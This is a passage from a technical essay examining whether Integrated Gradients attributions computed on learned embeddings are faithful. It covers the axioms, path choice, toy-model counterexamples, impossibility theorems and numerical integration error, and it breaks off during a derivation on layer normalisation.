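# Integrated Gradients on Learned Embeddings: Are the Explanations Faithful?

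## What Integrated Gradients computes and why it is applied to embeddings

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a positive or negative score. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and its output for a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form. For example, the method can brighten an image in small steps from black to its actual colours, recording at each step how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

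The same paper applied IG to text, and others have since applied it to medical records and genetic data. Because there is nothing halfway between "good" and no word at all, the steps have to be taken between embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the network has learned for its vocabulary. Most points on such a path match no word, and researchers disagree about whether scores computed from them describe what the model relies on.

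### Gradients and learned embeddings

The gradient of a function that takes several numbers and returns one is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.002, the slope for that pixel is about 0.2. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, which practitioners routinely read as measures of importance, and the gradient is the natural counterpart for a deep network.

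A gradient is defined only for an input that can change by small amounts. A language model receives each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an entry number in a vocabulary list. These numbers are only labels, so entries 4,012 and 4,013 may be unrelated, and there is no entry 4,012.5. The network uses the number to look up a row in a table. That row, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the token's learned embedding. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the network, so the vectors come to encode whatever about the word helps the predictions. The look-up has no gradient, but the network's output is differentiable almost everywhere with respect to the embedding vectors.

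Genotypes are a more surprising case, because they look like quantities. A person carries zero, one or two copies of the alternate version of a genetic variant. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 such variants. The network has three learned vectors for each variant, one each for 0, 1 and 2, so at 0.5 it has no output and therefore no gradient. A model linear in the count would accept 0.5 as an input.

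Taking the gradient with respect to a word's one-hot code, instead of its embedding, still amounts to a calculation in embedding space. A one-hot code is a row of zeros with a single one at the word's position. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that one can take a gradient with respect to this code by treating its entries as continuous. But multiplying a code with 0.5 at one word and 0.5 at another by the embedding table gives the average of the two words' embeddings.

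### Why one gradient is not enough

The simplest explanation of a prediction would be the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, computed at the actual input. This fails under saturation, when the output has flattened out and the gradient is tiny even for the inputs that produced the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for all larger $x$. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output changes by 1 and only $x$ could have caused this, yet the gradient at 2 is zero.

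Large networks behave much the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that the image classifier Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The largest gradients were to the left of and above the camera. When they blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradients were largest at pixels that the prediction did not depend on. They then dimmed thirty randomly chosen images and tracked the score for each as they restored the brightness. For most images, the score had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness.

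They found the same pattern in a language model. In 20 passages, they multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded the probability of the word that came next. With one exception, the probability started near zero, varied at intermediate factors and levelled off near 1. This suggests that the informative slopes lie somewhere between the baseline and the input.

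### The formula

IG therefore collects slopes along the whole way. Let $F$ be the network's output for one class, $x$ the input written as one long vector (for a sentence, all its embeddings end to end) and $x'$ the baseline, a vector of the same length. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the position on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

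The integral is the average slope of $F$ in direction $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the coordinate moves. For the function $f$ above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

In practice one replaces the integral by an average over $m$ equally spaced points:

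$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$ and to increase $m$ if the two differ. The remaining difference is the completeness gap.

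All this yields one score per coordinate, and so perhaps 768 scores for a single word, none of which means anything to a reader. The usual remedy adds them up with their signs. If word $t$ has an embedding of $D$ dimensions, its token score is

$$A_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x).$$

Niwarthana and colleagues write the same kind of score for a genetic variant as the dot product of the gradient and the displacement of the variant's embedding, accumulated along the path. Each coordinate counts toward exactly one token score, so the token scores and the coordinate scores have the same total.

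The 2016 language model shows the effect. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", it gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The plain gradients for the four words were between −0.0021 and 0.0054, with "more" at −0.0009. IG gave "more" a score of 0.6609 and "claimed" 0.1890, while "shareholders" and "the" received −0.1363 and −0.1814. These scores sum to 0.5322, close to the probability of "than".

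Averaging over the line does not fully remove saturation, because the flat stretch is still part of the line. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the output had made 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, a later version of the same classifier, that point came at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. The flat remainder accounted for only a tenth of the change in output, but its vector of scores was about 2.5 times as long as that of the steep part. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the flat part, so a user who checks only the total would miss them. The steep part alone also gave the better ranking in a test that blanked out pixels. The experiments covered only image networks, so they do not show how large the effect is on embeddings, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to images.

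The attributions also depend on whether $F$ is the class probability or the logit, the raw score from which the network's last step computes the probability. Miglani and colleagues show that this last step can shrink or amplify the slopes on the flat stretch, depending on how close the probability is to 1.

### A toy model

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with two features. Each is either absent, with embedding value 0, or present, with value 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second. The output is the product of the two values, $F(e_1, e_2) = e_1 e_2$, so it is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. From a zero baseline the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $e_1$ is $e_2$, the slope with respect to $e_2$ is $e_1$, and hence

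$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 .$$

The two scores sum to 6, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A common shortcut multiplies each input value by the gradient at the actual input, which gives scores of 6 and 6. These sum to 12, twice the output difference. The finite sum with ten steps gives 3.3 and 3.3, for a total of 6.6. This completeness gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.06 with a hundred steps.

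Halfway along the path, the embedding values are 1 and 1.5. No real input has these values, so (1, 1.5) is an unsupported point, as is every other point strictly between the two ends. The toy model outputs 1.5 there because it multiplies the two values, and multiplication works for all numbers. In a trained network, the data constrain the output only at combinations that occur, and the output between them is a by-product of the network's architecture and training.

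A second model with the output $1.5e_1 + e_2$ also returns 6 for this input, and IG again gives 3 and 3. But removing the first feature lowers the product to 0 and the sum only to 3, a difference the equal scores don't show. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in 2016 that importance scores cannot represent interactions of this kind. A score of 3 is thus a feature's share of the output, which may differ from the effect of removing it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also distinguish attribution from causal effect, the change in a prediction under an intervention on a feature, and list confusing the two among the main sources of misreading.

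### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) defend IG by listing properties that an attribution method should have and showing that IG has them. They borrowed this approach from the economics of cost sharing because they had found no reliable way to test attribution methods by experiment. If deleting the top-scoring pixels gave a strange result, they could not tell whether the cause was the model, the attribution method, or the deletion itself, which produces unnatural images.

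Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For IG it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Sensitivity has two parts. The first part requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the example of $f$ above, but any complete method meets it, because the one feature that differs must account for the entire difference in predictions. The second part requires a score of zero for any variable that the function does not mathematically depend on.

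Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical scores, however different their internal computations. IG meets this requirement because it uses only the gradients of the function that the network represents. In embedding space, though, "all inputs" means all vectors, including those that no real sentence produces, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on every real sentence.

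### Faithfulness and plausibility

These properties don't settle whether a method's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would act on it.

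They argue that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users who see explanations does not prove faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would reveal the errors, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. By this standard, the 2016 paper's comment that the high score for "more" makes sense, because "than" often follows "more" in English, is a judgement of plausibility. The score may also be faithful, but the comment is not evidence that it is.

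Completeness at least concerns the model and not the reader, but it constrains only the sum of the scores. In the toy model, scores of 6 and 0 would satisfy it as well as 3 and 3 do. It also holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, including a network with random weights, so confirming it verifies little beyond the arithmetic. Madsen and colleagues accordingly list axioms as one of several ways to validate an explanation, along with comparing it with random explanations and with models simple enough to read directly. They also report studies of text models in which the faithfulness of IG depended on the task.

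Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness in the literature: models that make the same predictions reason in the same way; a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly; and the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The toy model violates the third. Because every explanation simplifies, any method will have counterexamples, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input instead of whether it is faithful at all.

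### The choices that embeddings force on the user

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". When IG is applied to images, many of these assumptions are settled by convention: the baseline is a black image, and the path from it to the input is a straight line. For embeddings, the choice of baseline and path is open again.

The user must first choose where the path starts. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019: zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding, and the mean of all input embeddings. In every case, the markers for the beginning and end of the text keep their own vectors, so they score zero. For genotypes, Niwarthana and colleagues start from the actual genotype of a healthy person.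 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and requires the model to have learned a representation of "no information at this position" during training. Next-word training does not normally teach this, so the paper trains its model on texts with masked tokens. Even with a trained mask vector as the starting point, the line to a word's embedding still crosses points that training did not cover.

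The choice of path is a separate decision. In the toy model, a path that changes the second feature fully before changing the first gives scores of 6 and 0, and it satisfies completeness just as the straight line does. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on the straight line can lie far from any real word, so they bend the path to pass close to actual words. For one sentiment classifier, this cut the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to about 0.23. But even when each point is close to a real word, the words together may form a sentence that nobody would write. Niwarthana and colleagues raise the same objection for genotypes and route the path through complete genotypes of people in their data. The resulting ranking of variants correlated at only 0.41 with the straight-line ranking, so the choice of path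 substantially affects the explanation. Their path still passes through points that match no real genotype between one person and the next, as any continuous path must, because real inputs are isolated points.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the unsupported parts of the path do. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient method for large language models with a version that integrates from a zero baseline, and concludes that integration distorts the result because part of the path lies outside anything the model was built to process. But a difference between two explanations does not by itself show which one is faithful.

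Layer Integrated Gradients, available in software such as the Captum library, attributes the prediction to the output of a chosen layer. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) uses it at the embedding layer to find telling words in online advertisements. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extends the idea to units inside the network with a method called conductance. The input still moves from its baseline to its actual value, but the slopes are those at the hidden unit.

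The last step is to combine the scores, often by taking their signed sum over the embedding dimensions. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the length of the score vector, which discards the sign, and the mean of its entries. Describing a word's effect in general, rather than in one occurrence, also requires combining scores across texts. The advertisement study averages over all occurrences of a phrase, so a phrase that raises the prediction in half the texts and lowers it in the other half can end up with a score near zero.

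## What theory guarantees in embedding space

Sundararajan and colleagues defend IG by citing properties that include completeness and implementation invariance. Completeness still holds fully when IG is applied to embeddings, but implementation invariance guarantees much less. The proofs are short and also show which of the user's choices can change a token's score.

### Completeness holds on every continuous path

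Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that starts at the baseline $x'$ when $t=0$ and ends at the input $x$ when $t=1$. It has no jumps and consists of finitely many smooth pieces. The path-integral attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$A_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt ,$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which that coordinate moves. On a straight line the speed is constant and equals $x_i-x'_i$, which gives the formula for IG. Adding the scores over all coordinates gives

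$$\sum_i A_i=\int_0^1\sum_i \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt=\int_0^1\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt=F(x)-F(x').$$

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the path has corners, the argument applies to each piece, and the output at the end of one piece cancels the output at the start of the next. Niwarthana and colleagues rely on this cancellation for their path through the genotypes of real people.

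The only thing the proof assumes about the points on the path is that $F$ has a gradient there. It therefore holds whether the path stays close to real text or passes through regions far from any sentence, so a small completeness gap is not evidence that the path was sensible.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this condition is too weak, and they credit the correction to Lerma and Lucas. A line has no volume, so a function can be differentiable almost everywhere and still have no gradient anywhere on the integration path. For example, $\max(a,b)$ has no gradient at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Completeness holds if $F$ is continuously differentiable, or if $F$ has a bounded rate of change and is differentiable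 at almost every point on the path. The correction is minor in practice, because a trained network is unlikely to have a kink that runs exactly along the path.

### Different paths divide the same total differently

Completeness is one equation, and a sentence of twenty words has twenty token scores. In the toy model with output $e_1e_2$ and input (2, 3), consider the curves $(2t^p, 3t^q)$ for positive $p$ and $q$. All of them run from (0, 0) to (2, 3), and the scores are

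$$A_1=\int_0^1 3t^q\cdot 2p\,t^{p-1}\,dt=\frac{6p}{p+q},\qquad A_2=\frac{6q}{p+q}.$$

The straight line has $p=q=1$ and gives each feature a score of 3. With $p=3$ and $q=1$ the scores are 4.5 and 1.5, and other exponents can produce any split of the total of 6 into two positive parts. A path that overshoots can give a negative score. If the second feature rises to 4, then the first rises to 2, and finally the second falls back to 3, the scores are 8 and −2.

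The difference between the scores from two paths depends on how the features interact in the region between the paths. For two features, Green's theorem shows that the two values of $A_1$ differ, up to sign, by the integral of the mixed second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial e_1\partial e_2$ over that region. In the product model, this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference equals the region's area. The straight line and the path that moves the second feature first enclose a triangle of area 3, which matches the difference between the first feature's scores of 3 and 6 on those paths. With longer embeddings, differences in token scores depend in the same way on the mixed derivatives between coordinates of different tokens.

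If the model is additive across tokens, so that $F=\sum_t F_t(e_t)$, the cross-token derivatives are zero and the token score is $F_t(e_t)-F_t(e'_t)$ on every path. The choice of path therefore matters only when tokens interact, but modeling those interactions is the usual reason for using a deep network. The region between two paths also consists almost entirely of unsupported points.

Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with further axioms. Citing a theorem from the cost-sharing literature, they state that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, and the requirement that variables $F$ ignores receive a score of zero. Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their scores. Among single paths, only the straight line also preserves symmetry, which means that two variables receive equal scores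 if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Two different words rarely have equal embedding values, so symmetry seldom constrains how a method divides credit between them.

The argument for the straight line also fails if a method may average over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method does this and satisfies all the same axioms. It switches features from baseline to actual values one at a time and averages the resulting scores over every order. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, whereas Shapley–Shubik assigns one half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

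Changing the speed along a fixed path, by contrast, has no effect. If $t=s(u)$, where $s$ rises from 0 to 1, then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(s(u)))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(s(u))\,s'(u)\,du=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

Moving more slowly through part of a path samples more gradients there, but each covers a proportionally smaller distance, so the attributions stay the same. In the toy model, the path $(2t^2,3t^2)$ follows the straight line and again gives 3 and 3. The curve $(2t^3,3t)$ gives different attributions because the two features don't change in proportion, so the path leaves the straight line. Niwarthana and colleagues apply this to a method for health records that keeps the straight line but changes the speed of movement along it. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the attributions, so any benefit comes from a smaller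 numerical error.

### Two models with the same output for every real input

Implementation invariance covers only networks that agree at every vector in embedding space. An example that does not come from the literature, but is easy to check by hand, shows how much depends on this condition. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two feature values of the toy model and replace the product $ab$ by

$$G(a,b)=6\left(\frac a2\right)^{3}\left(\frac b3\right).$$

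Since $a$ is always 0 or 2 and $b$ is always 0 or 3, there are four real inputs. Both models return 6 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases. On the straight line from zero, the slopes of $G$ are $9\alpha^3$ and $2\alpha^3$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_a=2\int_0^1 9\alpha^3\,d\alpha=4.5,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_b=3\int_0^1 2\alpha^3\,d\alpha=1.5 .$$

The product gave each feature a score of 3. The scores still sum to 6, but the first feature now seems three times as important as the second.

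This doesn't break the axiom as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, because the two functions differ between the real inputs. Halfway along the line, for example, the product is 1.5 and $G$ is 0.375, though neither model's predictions depend on those values.

Inspecting the computation would not justify the new scores either. $G(a,b)$ equals $(a^3/4)\,b$, so a network can compute it by replacing $a$ with $a^3/4$ and then multiplying by $b$. The replacement leaves 0 and 2 unchanged, so on every actual input the multiplication receives the same numbers as in the original model. It is hard to see how both pairs of scores could be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Even if the replacement counts as an extra step of reasoning, it never changes a number the model handles.

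The discrepancy has no upper limit. Adding the term $c\,\frac a2\left(1-\frac a2\right)\frac b3$ to the product changes none of the four real outputs, because the term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 2. But it changes the scores to $3-c/6$ and $3+c/6$, which are −2 and 8 when $c=30$. Agreement on all real inputs therefore does not constrain how IG divides the total between the two features.

Training does not select functions at random, and it may well favour those that vary gently between embeddings. Whether it does has to be tested empirically, because the answer does not follow from any axiom.

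The Shapley–Shubik method avoids the problem because it evaluates the model only at combinations of actual and baseline values. In the toy model, all of these combinations are real inputs, and the method gives scores of 3 and 3 for each version. In a real text, the combinations are sequences of valid tokens, but they can be very unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this could distort the scores. The number of feature orderings also grows as the factorial of the number of features.

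### Changes of embedding that leave the scores alone

Networks that agree on every real input may also have different embedding tables. Suppose one network stores $\tilde e_t=Me_t$ wherever the other stores $e_t$, with $M$ an invertible matrix, and its later layers undo the change. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to a token's embedding and $\Delta$ the displacement of that embedding from the baseline, their counterparts in the new network are $(M^{-1})^{\top}g$ and $M\Delta$. The matrices cancel in the dot product:

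$$\big((M^{-1})^{\top}g\big)\cdot(M\Delta)=g^{\top}M^{-1}M\Delta=g\cdot\Delta .$$

A linear map also takes straight lines to straight lines and zero to zero, so the two networks give the same token scores for any baseline transformed by the same map, including the zero vector. In the toy model, storing the first feature as 0 and 20 and dividing the product by 10 makes the slope a tenth as large and the distance ten times as long, so the score is still 3.

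Adding a constant vector to every embedding is harmless for some baselines only. Add 1 to all values in the toy model, so that an absent feature has the value 1 and the present ones have 3 and 4. The output becomes $(\tilde e_1-1)(\tilde e_2-1)$, and the model treats every real input as before. From the zero vector, IG now gives

$$3\int_0^1(4\alpha-1)\,d\alpha=3,\qquad 4\int_0^1(3\alpha-1)\,d\alpha=2 .$$

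The total has dropped to 5 because the output at the zero vector is now 1. The zero vector no longer represents absence and is now an arbitrary, unsupported point. If the path starts at (1, 1), where both features are absent, the scores are 3 and 3 again. Baselines made of real token embeddings shift with the embedding table, as does the average embedding, but the zero vector stays fixed, so its meaning depends on where training happened to place the origin.

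The scores of single dimensions are less stable than their signed sum. Suppose a linear model adds up the first coordinates of all its word vectors, and two words have the embeddings (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). From a zero baseline, their scores by dimension are (2, 0) and (1.5, 0). If the whole embedding space is rotated by 45 degrees and the model is adjusted to match, the scores become (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). The signed sums are still 2 and 1.5, but the length of the first word's score vector falls from 2 to 1.41, while the second's stays at 1.5. Ranking by length would therefore reverse the order of the two words, although the models are equivalent at every point of the space. This counts against using the length of the score vector as a token score, which is one of the two options in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. The other option is the mean over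 dimensions, and rotation does not change it because it is the signed sum divided by a constant.

| Change to all embeddings, undone later in the network | Token score from a zero baseline | Token score from a baseline of real tokens | Scores by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching each dimension by its own factor | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Any invertible linear map, such as a rotation | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
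| Adding the same vector to all embeddings | can change | unchanged | can change from a zero baseline |
| A curved map, such as cubing | can change | can change | can change |

Niwarthana and colleagues state that their method does not preserve implementation invariance, since "functionally equivalent networks with different embeddings can produce different attributions", and that all embedding-space methods share this limitation. This is right if equivalence means equal outputs for all real genotypes, but different embeddings are not the main reason. Their score is a dot product of gradient and displacement, and their path consists of straight segments that begin at a real person's genotype. The score therefore does not change under any linear map or shift of the embeddings. The product and $G$ have identical embedding tables but still receive different scores.

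This is especially clear in genotype models, because each variant has only three vectors. Unless the three lie on one line, a linear map plus a shift can move them exactly onto the three vectors of any other such network. The two networks then have the same embedding table, so any remaining difference in the scores must come from how their later layers behave between the genotype vectors. Such an alignment is generally impossible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words in a space of several hundred dimensions.

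### Why one-at-a-time estimators are incomplete

A one-at-a-time estimator avoids the choice of a joint path by moving each feature separately, while all the others keep their actual values. Sequential Integrated Gradients does this for the words of a sentence. Niwarthana and colleagues analyse the version for genetic variants. Let $g$ be the person's genotype, $g'$ the baseline, and $(g_{-j},g'_j)$ the person's genotype with only variant $j$ reset to the baseline. The score of variant $j$ is

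$$\tilde A_j=f(g)-f(g_{-j},g'_j).$$

Integrating the gradient along the segment between these two points gives the same number, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The segments for different variants all end at $g$ but start at different points, so they do not form a single path and the cancellation in the completeness proof does not occur.

In the toy model, removing either feature lowers the output from 6 to 0, so each feature scores 6 and the scores sum to 12. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that feature, but the scores are not shares of the output, because the estimator counts the joint effect once for each feature. An interaction among $k$ features is counted $k$ times in the sum.

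If the model is additive, with $f(g)=c+\sum_j f_j(g_j)$, then $\tilde A_j=f_j(g_j)-f_j(g'_j)$ and the scores sum to $f(g)-f(g')$. Niwarthana and colleagues prove this and also claim the converse, that completeness holds only for additive models. The converse can fail for a single pair of input and baseline, because interactions can cancel. For example, the function $uv-vw$ of three binary features has scores of 1, 0 and −1 at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, and their sum matches the output difference of 0. The converse is true if completeness must hold for every pair. For two genotypes that differ in only two variants, the sum of the scores minus the output difference equals the interaction between those variants. If this interaction is zero for all such pairs, the model is additive.

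The same authors measured the gap in their Parkinson's disease model. With 50 steps, integrating along a separate segment for each variant left a normalised completeness gap of 0.38, compared with 0.011 for straight-line IG. The gap with separate segments was 0.39 at 10 steps, so it came from the use of separate segments rather than numerical integration error. Direct removal, which involves no integration, left a gap of 0.29. With the same baseline, direct removal and fine-grained integration along the segments should agree, so the two measurements probably differ in some detail of their setup.

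### A path on which every gradient is zero

IG can also satisfy completeness while giving every feature a score of zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the example $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). Along the straight line between these points, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. Because it stays negative, every gradient on the path is zero, and so are both IG scores. Yet at the nearby point (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1. They conclude that IG can miss features that influence the model.

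The example is correct, but the scores contain no error, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input and there is no change to distribute. If the two outputs had differed, completeness would have required a nonzero gradient somewhere along the path. IG does not measure how the output responds to a change that leads away from the path, and was never meant to. In a language model, that response would matter only if the embedding of some real token lay beyond the threshold.

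Pramanik and colleagues use the example to motivate a method that adds second derivatives, which describe curvature, and the effect of masking a token. But at the input (0, 0), the second derivatives are also zero because the function is flat there in every direction. Their argument is somewhat stronger for smooth activation functions, where a nearly flat stretch still has slight curvature. The example does show that a score of zero doesn't mean the model is insensitive to the feature, though it is commonly misread that way.

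### The impossibility theorem and its limits

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem that covers every complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP (a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values). Linearity has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the 2017 paper. It means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, the score of feature $j$ must equal the score its own function would receive alone.

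The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$ from its actual value, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a loan applicant's income increased. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the window of width $2\delta$ around that value. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the window with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

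Consider any rule that looks only at the attribution scores and then decides between two behaviours. Its specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the model shows the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores offers a better trade-off than such guessing.

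The proof constructs pairs of models that give a feature the same score but behave differently near the input. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)-f(x')$, so it depends only on the model's values at the input and the baseline. Let the input be 2, the baseline 0 and $\delta=0.5$. One model follows $x/3$ up to 1.5 and $x-1$ after that. The other follows $x$ up to 1.5 and $3-x$ after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature's score is 1 in both. But at the input, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. Adjusting the slope more than $\delta$ from the input can give any local behaviour any desired score.

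Because such pairs might seem contrived, Bilodeau and colleagues also examine the very simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, at the input 1 and for a certain range of baselines. In between a quarter and a half of these models, a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope. The plain gradient at the input always gives the correct slope. For sufficiently small changes to the input, it is provably reliable where IG is not, but it fails for larger changes.

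The theorem extends to groups of coordinates, so it covers tokens. But it then describes how the model responds to a small movement of an embedding, while most readers of a text explanation want to know what would happen if the word were missing or different. Bilodeau and colleagues restrict their proof to continuous inputs, though they expect it to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The toy models already show both kinds of failure for the question about missing words. The product and $G$ behave identically but receive different scores. The sum $1.5e_1+e_2$ receives the same scores as the product but responds differently when a feature is removed.

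The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores when nothing else about the model is known. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since IG does satisfy completeness and linearity. Nor does the theorem show that the scores of a particular trained network are misleading. If the network is linear, IG recovers its behaviour exactly, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training data and learning algorithms may produce networks with enough structure to make the scores informative.

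They tested this possibility on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different seeds, computed scores for 20 test examples, and compared the scores with the network's measured response when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. In almost all cases, IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the response and at identifying the features with the strongest effect. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. This is good evidence that ordinary training alone does not make IG reliable for local questions. It is weaker evidence about embeddings, because none of the tasks involved text and the test measured how well each method predicts the effect of small changes, which is what local methods are designed to do.

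Other impossibility theorems rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents one for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, along with a positive result for scores assigned to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that when several models fit the data about equally well, no ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable while also meeting a third requirement. That difficulty comes from the choice among models, and it would remain even if the scores for each model were undisputed.

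Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the question precisely and then query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a model depends on any of ten pixels, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. Testing a single word takes only one evaluation of the text with that word removed, which would distinguish the product from the sum in the toy example.

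## Numerical analysis: normalisation layers and integration error

Completeness holds exactly for the integral, but software approximates it with a sum over finitely many points. The approximation is accurate only if the gradient changes little from one point to the next. In transformers it often changes a lot, because normalisation layers repeatedly rescale the internal vectors to a standard size. When the path starts at zero, this rescaling can cause most of the change in output to occur in the first hundredth of the path, where a typical sum takes no samples.

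### Layer normalisation and RMSNorm

Layer normalisation acts on one token's vector at a time. If the vector $x$ has $N$ entries with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the output is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root-mean-square size $r$ of the vector:

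$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon}},\qquad r^2=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N x_j^2 .$$

Both operations usually then multiply each entry by a learned number, and layer normalisation also adds a learned shift. Neither step affects the argument below.

Multiplying the vector by a factor $\alpha$ gives

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x)_i=\frac{\alpha(x_i-\mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} ,$$

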